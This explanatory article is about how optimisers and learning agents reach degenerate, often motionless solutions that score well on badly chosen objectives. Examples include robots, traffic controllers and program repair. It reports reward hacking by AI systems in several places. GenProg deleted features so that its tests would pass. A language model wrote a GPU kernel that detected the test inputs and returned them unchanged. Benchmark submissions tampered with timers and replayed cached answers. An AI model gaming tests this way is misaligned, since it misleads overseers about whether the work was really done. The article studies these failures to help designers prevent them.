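# Inactive agents as degenerate solutions: how simulated safety and time scores are gamed by never moving

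## What does it mean to game a safety score by doing nothing?

An inactive agent is a simulated robot, vehicle or program that stays still or does nothing to advance its intended task. Such agents turn up as unwanted solutions in simulation-based optimisation, where a computer searches for a good design or behaviour by running candidates in a simulator and scoring the results. For example, if the score counts collisions and lower is better, a delivery robot that never leaves its starting point gets a perfect score without delivering any parcels. Researchers have seen versions of this in simulated creatures, motorway traffic, driving models and programs that repair other programs.

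### The optimisation loop

Engineers use simulation when they have no formula for how good a design is. *Review of Large-Scale Simulation Optimization* (2024) defines the field as problems whose objective or constraints have no analytical form and can only be evaluated by running simulation experiments. *Simulation optimization* (Amaran, Sahinidis and colleagues, 2017) uses much the same definition but specifies a stochastic simulation, in which chance can make two runs of the same design come out differently.

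In each pass of the loop, a program proposes a candidate, simulates it, scores the run, and then keeps, discards or adjusts the candidate. It may repeat this thousands or millions of times. The designer's purpose affects the search only through the score, so the program treats two candidates with the same score as equally good, however differently they behaved.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and drops the rest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot scored by how far it walks before it falls. The program breeds from the controllers that travelled farthest, since some of their offspring may go farther still.

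Random search can work with a single candidate. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) describes a version in which the candidate is a set of numbers, θ, that determines how a robot turns sensor readings into motor commands. The program picks a random direction δ and runs the robot twice, with θ moved slightly along δ and then slightly the opposite way. It then shifts θ towards whichever side earned more reward, in proportion to the difference. In practice it averages over several directions before each shift. With a few refinements, this method matched the best methods of the day on standard simulated walking tasks and used at most a fifteenth of the computation of the fastest competitor. The search starts with θ at zero. Because the controllers multiply the sensor readings by θ, the first candidate sends a zero command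 to every motor and so does nothing.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, and Mania and colleagues treat their random search as one form of it. The agent collects reward as it acts, and the learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the long-run total. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *AI Finds A Way* with a cleaning robot that gets positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative reward for breaking it. Without the positive rewards, the robot could do no better than to leave the mug alone.

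The same loop is also useful for designing buildings and escape routes, as Helbing and Johansson (2013) describe in *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics*. Crowds jam at bottlenecks. They can also jam where a corridor gets wider, because people spread out to overtake and then have to squeeze back into the main stream. To find better layouts, a program varies the position and shape of walls, exits and staircases, simulates a crowd walking through, and scores the flow. One such method scatters obstacles on a grid with some randomness, so it can try layouts nobody has drawn. It then merges small neighbouring obstacles into larger ones with smooth edges, and repeats. For a bottleneck on an escape route, it produced a funnel and a zigzag. The bends in a zigzag change the direction in which people push. In simulations of a stadium exit where some people had fallen, a zigzag staircase halved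 the average pressure on the crowd at that spot.

Helbing and Johansson score a layout on efficiency and comfort. Efficiency is each pedestrian's speed towards the goal divided by their preferred speed, averaged over the crowd. It is 1 when everyone walks freely and 0 when everyone stands still. Comfort starts at 1 and falls as people change velocity to avoid each other. Comfort alone is a flawed measure, because a crowd creeping forward at a steady centimetre per second never changes velocity and so gets a perfect score. That crowd's efficiency is close to zero, though, and Helbing and Johansson look for the layout that does best on both scores.

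### Objectives, proxies and policies

The *objective* is the number that the search maximises or minimises. Researchers call it fitness in evolutionary search and reward in reinforcement learning. Often what the designer wants is hard to measure or happens too rarely to learn from, so the designer substitutes a *proxy objective*, something measurable that is expected to correlate with it. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from NetHack, a game whose goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Learning agents succeed so rarely that rewarding only success teaches them nothing, so researchers commonly train them on the game's running score. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

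A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. An *inactive policy* is one under which the agent stays still or does nothing that advances the task. This includes an agent that moves without making progress, such as a robot turning on the spot. Deciding whether an agent is still also requires a threshold. The traffic simulator SUMO counts a car at the head of a queue as waiting while its speed is below 0.1 metres per second. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), a paper on simulated road users, counts an agent as stalled if it moves less than 0.1 metres in one step of the simulation. This count was necessary because an early version of the model did well on a speed measure even though most of the agents it was steering had stalled.

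A *degenerate solution* is a candidate that scores well on the objective without doing the intended task. Many of these solutions are active. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Other degenerate solutions do almost nothing, and Lehman and colleagues collected several examples. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. GenProg, a program-repair system working under a limit on processor time, produced programs that used no processor time because they slept forever. When GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program and the tests checked only whether the output was in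 order, it made the program return an empty list.

*Reward hacking*, or *specification gaming*, means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving what its designer intended. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as doing well on the proxy reward and poorly on the true one, and restates a more precise condition from Skalse and colleagues (2022). A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that the proxy ranks A strictly above B while the true reward ranks A strictly below B. For inactive agents, A is "stay put" and B is some policy that does the job. Because the condition depends only on the two rankings, a proxy can be hackable even if no search has found the policy that exposes it.

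"Gaming" and "hacking" misleadingly suggest that the systems described here cheat. Dharna and colleagues point out that the NetHack agents had no signal that camping was undesirable. The agents were maximising the feedback they got.

### Why the agent is standing still

A designer who sees simulated robots standing still can't tell what went wrong just by watching them, and each possible cause needs a different fix. Standing still may be the best possible solution to the objective as written. It may be a mediocre solution where the search got stuck. Or a flaw in the simulator may give standing still a score it could never earn in reality.

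A motorway on-ramp example in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows that inaction can be the true optimum of a badly chosen objective. A learning algorithm controls some of the vehicles in a traffic simulation, including a car waiting to merge. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy is the average velocity of all the cars. The algorithm learns to park the merging car on the ramp indefinitely. Traffic on the main road then never has to slow down to let it in, which raises the average more than the parked car's zero velocity lowers it. Commute times on the ramp grow without limit. A more thorough search would not fix this, because parking the car maximises the proxy. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) describes a similar failure called *degenerate parking*, in which an agent meant to gather data along the boundary of familiar territory reaches a safe spot on the boundary and stops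 there because moving on would risk a penalty.

At a *local optimum*, some moving policy scores higher, but no small change to the current policy improves the score, so the search stays where it is. Mania and colleagues note that many reinforcement learning methods end up in such places. A likely example comes from *Sight Over Site* (2025), on training a robot to inspect objects. During training the robot often rotated in place until time ran out. Driving to the inspection point would have scored higher, because moving towards it earned reward and running out of time carried the same penalty as a collision. *Sight Over Site* added a penalty for staying within a small neighbourhood for more than three consecutive steps, and reports that it was particularly effective at getting the robot out of local minima. The original reward is better evidence of a local optimum than the success of this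 penalty, because adding a penalty also changes the objective.

The traffic simulator SUMO has a rule that could reward inaction by accident. By default, when a car has stood at the head of a queue at a junction for 300 seconds, SUMO assumes gridlock and moves the car to the next free road on its route. If there is no room there, SUMO takes the car off the network, advances it along the route at the average speed of traffic, and tries to put it back further on. A car controlled by a policy that never drives could, in principle, reach its destination this way. SUMO's documentation presents the rule as a remedy for gridlock and records no policy that exploited it, but researchers still have to plan around it. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026), a study of blocked roads, kept the rule on but exempted the blocking vehicles and the queues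 behind them. Without that exemption, SUMO would have cleared away the incident under study.

A real case comes from the combat game StarCraft II, though the agents in it did move. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that his team's agents had nicely rising scores in early experiments, but when someone watched them play, it turned out they had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought rather well. The objective, winning, accurately described what the researchers wanted, and they fixed the problem by changing the boundary.

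A simulator flaw can also make an extreme action score like inaction. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring it higher when it caused less mechanical stress. Lehman and colleagues report that the search almost at once found controllers with near-perfect scores. These controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed in memory, and the simulator recorded it as zero.

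One way to separate these causes is to write a crude moving policy by hand and score it in the same simulator. If it beats the motionless agent, the search was stuck. If it loses, the objective or the simulator is suspect, although the policy may simply be too clumsy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate faults. The check for reward hacking is whether the reward contains a loophole, and the check for simulator bugs is whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour.

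Researchers disagree on whether exploiting a simulator counts as reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues say it does, because the designer specified the task with false assumptions about the physics. Lehman and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, "unintended debugging". Dharna and colleagues also separate them, but concede that the classification can depend on the fix: if the StarCraft researchers had penalised agents for letting the built-in AI take over, the same behaviour would have been classed as a flawed reward. For someone whose simulated robot won't move, knowing the cause is more useful than knowing which label applies.

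### Ten robots in a corridor

In an invented example, ten robots stand at the entrance to a corridor, and each must walk 20 metres to an exit at the other end. They walk at 1 metre per second, so an unbroken walk takes 20 seconds. Each metre walked carries a 0.01 chance of a collision. A robot's *exposure*, the amount of activity during which harm can occur, is the number of metres it walks, so a robot that stays at the entrance has zero exposure.

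The search tunes the policy, which determines at each moment whether a robot walks or stays put. We assume the simulator is accurate, so any problem must come from the objective or the search. The designer wants every robot to arrive, with few collisions on the way. She would prefer ten arrivals with a couple of collisions to ten undamaged robots still standing at the entrance.

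## Why can an agent that never moves get the best score?

If a score counts only harm, the best possible score is zero, and an agent that never does anything risky scores zero. Scores based on time have a related fault when they leave out agents that never finish.

### Zero exposure

Let H be the harm a policy is expected to cause and E its exposure. The argument rests on two assumptions:

- Harm is never negative, so H is at least 0 for every policy.
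- Harm arises only through exposure, so H is 0 whenever E is 0.

An inactive policy has zero exposure and therefore zero harm. Any other policy can at most match that, however well it is designed.

Suppose the objective in the corridor is to minimize the expected number of collisions. If all ten robots walk, they cover 200 metres between them at 0.01 collisions per metre, so the score is 2. If five walk, the score is 1, and if none walk, it is 0. Each metre the search cuts from the plan lowers the score by 0.01.

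Making walking safer never puts the walking robots ahead of the ones that stand still. If an engineer made walking a hundred times safer, ten walkers would still average 0.02 collisions and score worse than ten robots standing at the entrance. If walking carried no risk, both groups would score 0 and the search would not favor the group that arrives. The designer prefers the ten arrivals even with two collisions, so the collision count is hackable.

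In many settings, an agent that stands still can be harmed because something else can hit it. Suppose carts that the search does not control also use the corridor, and each run lasts 60 seconds. A robot that walks out has 0.2 expected collisions and is then out of danger, while a robot that stays put can be hit for the full 60 seconds. If carts hit a standing robot more than once every 300 seconds on average, it has more than 0.2 expected collisions per run, so walking out gets the better score.

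A still agent can also block others. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* lists stalled vehicles alongside crashes as events that cut a road's capacity without warning. If a robot stops halfway down a narrow corridor, others might collide as they squeeze past it, and a count of everyone's collisions would include those. But this penalizes stopping only if the others keep moving, and a search that controls all ten robots can stop them all. The exceptions matter most when the search controls one vehicle in traffic that keeps moving whatever that vehicle does.

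### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to prove programs correct. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) deals with programs made of several processes running at once, whose steps can interleave in too many ways to test them all. It distinguishes two types of property that a proof has to cover. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen.

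One of his examples of a safety property is partial correctness, which means that if a program starts with the correct input and stops, it has produced the correct output. A program in an endless loop satisfies this because it never stops. The matching liveness property is that the program eventually stops.

In Lamport's first worked example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. He proves that the first never adds a message to a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer. Two processes that did nothing would also meet both conditions. The safety proof allows executions in which only one process ever runs, and Lamport notes that he has to exclude those before he can prove any liveness property.

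*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction precise. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a point after which no continuation could bring it back into P. Once two robots have collided, nothing they do later makes it true that they never collided.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of an execution has some continuation that puts it in P. However long a robot has stood at the entrance, it could still walk to the exit.

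Alpern and Schneider point out that a safety property can never require that something happens "sometime, as opposed to always". They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Ideally, the designer wants every robot in the corridor to reach the exit and none to collide. The collision count measures only the safety half of this goal, which a robot that never moves satisfies perfectly.

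A requirement to make progress needs careful wording. Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness*, part of an online tutorial, uses the example of mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in a critical section of their code at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially obeys this rule. Lamport adds the requirements that processes keep taking steps when they can and that any process that starts trying to enter eventually gets in. He does not require every process to enter repeatedly, because a process with no need to enter may stop for good.

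The requirement can also apply to each process or only to the group, and the group version is weaker. It requires only that whenever some process is trying to enter, some process gets in. Lamport gives an algorithm that meets this condition, but a checking program finds an execution in which one process waits forever while others go in and out. In the corridor, "some robot reaches the exit" would be just as weak, since one robot could satisfy it while the other nine stood still.

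Every simulation run ends, so no run can violate a pure liveness property such as "eventually reaches the exit". A robot that stands still for ten minutes might still have left later. In practice the designer has to set a deadline, such as "reaches the exit within 60 seconds". Lamport observes that a claim with a deadline is formally a safety property, because a finite part of the execution is enough to refute it. Hillel Wayne writes in the programming newsletter Computer Things that a system satisfies all safety properties if it just sits there and does nothing. That is a good rule of thumb for prohibitions such as "never collide", but it is too broad for the formal definition, which also covers deadlines that a motionless robot would miss.

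### An objective with nothing but warnings

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) studies agents whose only objective is to avoid bad events. The agents receive no reward, only an aversive signal, which is a yes-or-no flag that something bad has happened. Ameloot calls an agent optimal if it can learn to avoid aversive signals forever.

Ameloot's algorithm, A-learning, starts with a list of every observation-action pair. It permanently removes any pair that leads to an aversive signal or to a situation where no permitted actions remain. He proves that if some policy reliably avoids all aversive signals, the algorithm never removes that policy's pairs.

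This definition of optimal doesn't include a task, so the designer has to express the task through an aversive signal. Ameloot does this in a navigation problem on a grid, where the agent can step to a neighbouring square or wait. It has to reach a target square within a time limit, and then it gets a new target. The agent receives an aversive signal only when time runs out. Without that signal, A-learning would never rule out any action, so an agent that waited forever or moved at random would count as optimal.

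If collisions are the only aversive signal in the corridor, any step the robot takes can trigger one. Given enough trials, A-learning rules out walking everywhere and leaves only waiting. Adding a time limit doesn't solve the problem, because waiting then leads to an aversive signal too, and the robot at the entrance has no permitted action left. Because A-learning only permits or forbids actions, it can't represent the designer's trade-off between collisions and arrivals.

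### Averages over those who finish

A designer might score the robots on speed instead of harm. The usual measure is mean travel time, and the result depends on whose times are included.

When all ten robots walk from the entrance, the mean is 20 seconds. If one robot instead starts 2 metres from the exit and walks out while the other nine never move, the mean over arrivals is 2 seconds. If the other nine also walk out, the mean rises to 18.2 seconds, which is a worse score. In general, an average over arrivals improves whenever an agent slower than the average fails to arrive.

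The best policy on this score is to let the easiest trip finish and hold back the rest. Complete stillness would not work, because the average can't be computed without at least one arrival. Even when all the trips are equally long, sending more than one robot does not improve the score. If the robots slow each other down, sending fewer improves it.

Averages of this kind are common in traffic research. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control* (2022) defines average travel time and average delay over completed trips only. *DynSTGAT* (2021), which presents a learned traffic-light controller, leaves out vehicles that have not reached their destination when the simulation ends. A controller could in principle exploit this by holding a congested side street at red until the end of the run, so none of the cars there would count. In robot navigation, *GaussFly* (2026) averages the time to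 reach the goal over successful attempts.

All three also measure how many vehicles or attempts finish, so a reader can notice when a short average time comes with few arrivals, but a search that minimises only the average time doesn't use that count.

*A Parallel Hybrid Action Space Reinforcement Learning Model* (2025) criticises the standard average travel time over all vehicles because the simulation clears the remaining backlog too early at the end of a run, which makes travel times look shorter than they were. It replaces that average with the travel time of vehicles that arrived and the share of all vehicles that arrived within an hour.

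Sensors can also miss vehicles. *Learned Network Dynamics* considers a traffic-light controller that minimises the queues its detectors can measure. It may hold cars further back, where no detector counts them. To prevent this, the study adds the cars stopped upstream to the quantity the controller minimises, but cars beyond the upstream zone remain uncounted.

Aharoni (2026), in *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control*, charges time to every trip that a driver sets out to make. His simulation covers a street network taken from a map of central Tel Aviv. At each moment in a one-hour window, he counts three groups:

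- vehicles on the road
- vehicles waiting to enter the network
- trips lost during the window, because the driver gave up after waiting 300 seconds to enter or the simulator removed a vehicle that had stood still for 400 seconds

He adds these counts up over the hour and divides by the number of trips that drivers tried to start in it.

In the corridor with a 60-second window, this method gives a motionless robot a time of 60 seconds. If the robot near the exit walks out and the other nine stand still, the score is 54.2 seconds. If all ten walk, it is 18.2 seconds. The ranking now matches what the designer wants. But the window has to be longer than the trip. With a 20-second window, a robot that walks from the entrance and one that never moves would both get 20 seconds.

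In Aharoni's own results with the heaviest traffic, the simulator removed about 249 stationary vehicles an hour under the worst of his eight signal settings, against about five under the better ones. An average over completed trips would have left those journeys out. His penalty for these vehicles is only partial because it stops when the window closes, so a vehicle removed one minute before the end adds just one more minute. An evacuation planner can be stricter and compare plans first on how many people fail to get out, using time only to break ties.

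### Harm per hour and harm per kilometre

Another option is to keep counting harm but divide it by the amount of activity. Whether a robot can improve its score by standing still then depends on the denominator. The table shows four things one robot in the corridor could do, assuming that a robot is safe while it stands still.

| Behaviour | Expected collisions | Collisions per hour | Collisions per kilometre |
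|---|---|---|---|
| Walks out in 20 seconds, and the clock stops | 0.2 | 36 | 10 |
| Walks out, then stands for the rest of an hour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Walks 1 metre, then stands for the rest of an hour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Stands for the whole hour | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

When harm is measured per hour, a robot that never moves gets a perfect score of zero. Idling also lowers the rate for a robot that does move. If it walks out and then stands still for the rest of the hour, it has the same number of collisions as a robot whose clock stops at the exit, but its hourly rate is 180 times lower.

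Measuring harm per kilometre removes the incentive to stand still, since standing adds no distance. But it gives the robot no reason to reach its destination, because walking 1 metre gives the same expected rate as walking all 20. A robot could also lower its harm rate by pacing up and down an empty stretch where collisions are rare.

Short distances also make the rate unreliable. Each run gives only one sample of the rate, and it takes many runs to estimate the expected value. A robot that walks 1 metre has no collision in 99 runs out of 100, and so gets a perfect score of zero in those runs. In the remaining run it has one collision in one metre, a rate of 1,000 per kilometre. If all ten robots walk the full distance, only about 13 per cent of runs have no collisions. A search that tries each candidate once and keeps the best score will therefore tend to favour robots that barely move,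 even though the true rates are equal.

For a robot that never moves, harm per kilometre is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The programmer has to decide what the software should return in this case, and some ordinary choices give the robot a score of zero, the best possible. One is to return zero whenever the distance is zero. Another is to add a tiny amount to the denominator to prevent an error.

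Many programs instead produce a special value called NaN, for "not a number". Testing whether NaN is lower or higher than another number always gives false. A search that replaces its best candidate only when a new one scores lower will therefore never adopt a motionless robot that appears later, but it will also never replace one that was the first candidate. It is safer to give zero distance the worst possible score explicitly, or to multiply a safety score by progress so that an agent with no progress scores zero.

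### Programs that skip the work

A candidate program can do the equivalent of standing still by not computing the result. Code that does less usually runs faster, and it can pass any test that doesn't check for the missing work.

The repair system GenProg "fixed" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, and it did something similar on real software. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. All three generate changes to a faulty program and accept any change that passes a set of tests. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects.

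Qi and colleagues found that only 110 of GenProg's 414 reported patches gave the right output on the tests used to accept them. Many of the others passed because the test scripts checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, which usually means no error occurred. For libtiff, a set of tools for image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked nothing else, so a program could pass them without producing a correct image.

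Qi and colleagues judged 104 of the 110 patches that did pass the tests equivalent to a single deletion, meaning each removed one line or block of code or made a function return early. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made that test pass without breaking the others. Some patches left programs unable to do standard jobs such as decompressing files. Others removed a badly written overflow check and so reopened a security hole that a remote attacker could use to run code. GenProg produced correct patches for only 2 of the 105 defects.

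Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only delete code, to see how much deletion alone could achieve. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, 10 for RSRepair and 27 for AE. Kali did at least as well as these three more elaborate systems, which is strong evidence that the tests were rewarding deletion. Three of Kali's repairs were correct, so deleting code is sometimes the right fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) used Kali to study such patches further.

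Better tests stopped the deletions but did not lead to good repairs. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added cases that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One explanation they offer is that GenProg could not generate most of the correct repairs. If so, the deletions were the only passing patches it could find.

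Language models that write code now produce similar shortcuts. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations in parallel on graphics chips. It starts from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models try to write faster versions of 250 calculations written in the standard PyTorch library. Zhang and colleagues took five attempts per task from each model and kept the fastest one that gave correct answers.

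One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all other numbers alone. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if its dimensions matched those of the test data. The program passed the test and scored a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark.

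Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate because the program contains a real ReLU kernel for inputs of any other size. The size check does show that the model fitted the shortcut to the test. The model's prompt also showed how the test data would be generated, and returning the input is the correct answer for that data. The shortcut failed when Zhang and colleagues reran the tests with the signs of the inputs flipped.

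Shortcuts like these explain only part of the gap between reported and real performance. GPT-5.5's average speedup across the benchmark fell from 1.43 to 0.88, slower than PyTorch, under the stricter evaluation. Most of that drop came from comparing its kernels with a properly configured PyTorch. On the simplest tasks, where skipping work is easiest, the additional tests alone cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. Some kernels that failed those tests had ordinary numerical errors.

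Skipping the calculation is only one way to fake a fast kernel. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for GPU code, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent of the total, as reward hacks. Of these, 259 did the calculation at lower precision than the task required, 134 tampered with the timing functions, and 67 stored the correct answer while the benchmark was checking it and replayed it when the timer was running.

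Requiring visible activity doesn't necessarily help, because a program can appear active without doing useful work. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists custom kernels that contribute nothing to the result because they copy their input without changing it, the program discards their output, or the program defines them but never runs them. The study uses a tool that traces which code can run, along with a language model judge, to look for these cases.

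Doing nothing can be the correct solution to a badly chosen task. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose answer is zero for every input. In one of them, the calculation first replaces every positive number with zero and later replaces every negative number with zero, so the result is always zero. A program that returns zeros without calculating anything is always correct and scores a speedup of 30 to 200 times. Testing more inputs could not expose it, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the three tasks from the benchmark.

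## Why does search settle on standing still when moving would score higher?

An agent can also end up motionless under an objective that ranks moving above standing still. This happens when moving scores higher only once the agent does it well or reaches the goal. Its first clumsy attempts then score worse than staying put, so a search that favors higher scores abandons them.

### A dip between standing still and arriving

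Suppose the designer of the corridor gives a robot one point for reaching the exit and subtracts one point for each collision. A robot that walks the full 20 metres averages 0.2 collisions, so its expected score is 0.8. One that stays at the entrance scores 0, so the objective correctly ranks walking above standing still.

In a simplified example, the search tunes one number, the distance the robot walks before it stops, and changes it by 1 metre at a time. The table gives the expected scores. The last column uses a different objective, which awards 0.05 points for every metre instead of one point at the exit.

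| Metres walked | One point at the exit | 0.05 points per metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 19 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the only reward is at the exit, a search that starts at 0 metres tries 1 metre, loses 0.01 points and goes back. A search that starts at 10 metres scores higher at 9 and lower at 11, so it also moves back to the entrance. It has to start at 19 metres to find the exit. Rewarding each metre instead leaves the scores for standing still and for reaching the exit unchanged, but every extra metre raises the score, so the search reaches the exit from any starting point.

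Moving at random rarely gets the robot across the dip. If it steps 1 metre forward or back each second with equal chance, and stays put when it tries to back out through the entrance, it reaches the exit within 60 seconds in about 1.6 per cent of runs. It walks about 54 metres per run, so its average score, including the successful runs, is roughly −0.5, which is worse than standing still.

Lack of skill makes the dip deeper. If an untrained robot has 0.06 collisions per metre, it loses an average of 1.2 points to collisions over the full walk and scores −0.2. Walking becomes worthwhile only when the rate drops below 0.05, but a robot that has stopped walking gets no practice at avoiding collisions.

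### The humanoid that learned to stand

The best-known case comes from Mania and colleagues, who tested their random search on six walking and swimming tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In four of the tasks, the standard reward includes a *survival bonus*, a fixed amount for every time step the robot stays upright. The Humanoid, a simulated body with two arms and two legs, gets 5 points per step. If it stands still for 1,000 steps, it gets 5,000 points minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing. The search found policies that did this, which Mania and colleagues call "likely local optima".

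The update rule helps to explain why. In each round, the program nudges the policy's parameters θ by a distance ν both ways along N random directions, δ₁ to δ_N, and sets

new θ = θ + (α/N) × Σ [r(θ + νδₖ) − r(θ − νδₖ)] δₖ

where r is the total reward from one run and α sets the size of the change. On average, this follows the slope of a smoothed objective, which is the mean score of the policies scattered around θ. If most of the policies near a standing one soon fall over, the smoothed slope leads towards steadier standing.

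If the bonus is b per step and a run lasts T steps, every policy that stays upright to the end collects bT, whether it walks or stands, so the bonus does not change the gap between a reliable walker and a motionless one. But a policy that falls at step t loses b(T − t), which deepens the dip in score between standing still and walking well. A Humanoid that tries to walk and falls at step 100 gives up 4,500 points, which it would have to earn back by moving forward in those 100 steps.

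Mania and colleagues fixed the problem by subtracting the bonus during training, but they still evaluated the finished policies with the standard reward, bonus included. Their best Humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500 points, the highest published average at the time, so standing still scored far below what was achievable under the original reward.

It is less certain that standing still was strictly a local optimum. A Humanoid that falls forward at the very end of a run gets slightly more than 5,000 points, which beats standing. But these policies respond only to the robot's current state and have no clock, which would make such a fall hard to time, and falling early loses many points.

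The bonus had also distorted how researchers measured success. Earlier studies counted how many runs a method needed to reach 2,500 or 5,280 points on the Humanoid task. A motionless Humanoid easily passes the first threshold and comes close to the second. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead.

Removing the bonus did not eliminate every local optimum. In training runs from 100 random seeds, some Humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, later found the same stand-still policies on a newer version of the task. They trained neural networks with evolution strategies, a close relative of random search, and also removed the 5-point bonus during training.

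### Why some methods need the bonus

Removing the survival bonus can also make things worse. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) used the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 to train a two-legged robot, Walker2D, with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They averaged the results over ten runs and left the bonus out when testing the policies, for a fair comparison.

A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the robot had too much trouble discovering a basic gait and fell forward instead, which earns a little reward for forward speed before the run ends. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step. Both failures are local optima. The effect of a bonus depends on how large it is relative to the reward for moving, so a bonus of 5 isn't too large in every setup.

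Mania and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers included the bonuses for staying upright to help *stochastic* policies, which choose their actions partly at random. Such a policy keeps moving even when it is mostly standing, so the bonus gives it more time to find a useful step by chance. Mania and colleagues used deterministic policies, which always produce the same motor commands from the same sensor readings. Once such a policy stands securely, it does little else for the rest of the run.

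This can't be the whole explanation, because TD3 also trains a deterministic policy. But TD3 adds random noise to each action during training and learns from individual steps. A second network estimates how much reward will follow from each state and action, so a good step can count in its favour even if the robot falls later in the run. Random search gets only the total for the whole run, where an early fall can easily hide the value of one good step. A moderate bonus gives a method like TD3 more steps to learn from. Reda and colleagues tested only TD3 and warn that other algorithms may respond differently.

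How the policy controls the joints also affects whether it learns to stand still. In most of these benchmarks, the policy sets the turning force at each joint. In another experiment, Reda and colleagues had it choose target angles instead, and a separate controller moved the joints towards them. Standing then became very easy to learn, because a constant set of angles holds the robot in a standing pose and collects the bonus. The problem was worst for Walker2D, so they first trained it from a wider range of starting poses and switched to the usual one once it had a basic gait. The wider range probably helps because no single set of angles will keep the robot upright from every starting pose. For the other robots, they added more random noise to the actions instead.

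Designers still use survival bonuses. *RuN* (2025), which trains the Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk and run, gives a weight of 1 to staying upright and −200 to a run that ends early. In the driving simulator nuPlan, every run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) added a survival bonus there to give cars that had finished a reason to keep avoiding collisions. It mainly rewarded completing the route, and the trained cars completed more than 90 per cent of it on average.

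### The mountain car

The continuous mountain car, a standard test problem, has the same trap without any survival bonus. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to the right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The car has to roll back and forth to build up speed.

Gymnasium's official documentation, *Mountain Car Continuous*, gives the rules of the task. At each step the agent picks a force *a* between −1 and 1, and the car's velocity changes by 0.0015*a* − 0.0025 cos(3*x*), where *x* is the car's position. The car starts at rest with *x* between −0.6 and −0.4, and the flag is at 0.45. Each step subtracts 0.1*a*² points from the score, and reaching the flag adds 100. A run ends at the flag or after 999 steps.

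Some simple policies show the shape of the landscape:

- A car that never uses its engine scores exactly 0.
- A car that pushes right at full force for the whole run never gets past about x = 0.1. It pays 0.1 points on each of 999 steps and scores −99.9.
- A car that picks a random force at each step pays about 33 points over a full run, and scores −33 unless it happens to reach the flag.
- A car that reaches the flag always scores above 0, because the most it can pay for effort is 99.9 points and the flag is worth 100.

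Any successful run therefore scores higher than doing nothing. But a car that pushes at random would have to succeed in at least a quarter of its runs before its average score rose above zero. Until the agent reaches the flag, less force means a higher score in every run it has seen. The Gym wiki's *MountainCarContinuous v0* page, written for an earlier release, warns that an agent which misses the target for too long "will figure out that it is better not to move". The page counts the task as solved at a score above 90.

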